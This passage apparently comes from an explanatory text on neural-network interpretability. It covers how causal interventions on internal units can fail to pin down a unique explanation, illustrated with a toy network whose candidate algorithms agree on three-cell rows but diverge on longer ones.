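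Underdetermination is therefore still a problem inside the network, even with interventions. In the two-unit network from earlier, for example, setting unit 2 to 9 shows that the answer depends on unit 2, but not how the network calculates unit 2's normal value. It might find the second smallest code, or it might add up all the codes and subtract the largest and the smallest. Both methods give 5 for 2, 5, 7, and they agree on every row of three. To tell them apart from the inside, we would have to intervene on the earlier steps, and the same question could then arise about those.

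Whether this matters depends on where we want to use the system. If every row has three cells, the two methods give the same answer. But for the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the second smallest code is 2, while the total minus the largest and smallest is 9. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets us predict or control the network. A tester needs those predictions to cover new inputs, because two explanations that fit the network equally well on the old inputs may disagree on new ones.

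Interventions still rule out many wrong explanations. Li and Webb's two kinds of network had almost equal scores on familiar prompts, but the intervention clearly distinguished them. Part of the ambiguity in the XOR experiment may come from its size, since two inputs have only four combinations and allow few interventions. A larger task allows many more, but a larger network also has far more groups of units in which a wrong explanation could fit by chance, too many to check.

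An internal explanation is more convincing if it predicts behaviour that nobody has tested yet. For example, if a network recognises the pattern ABA only by the words used as A, it should fail when those words are used as B. A tester can check this without examining the network's internals again.
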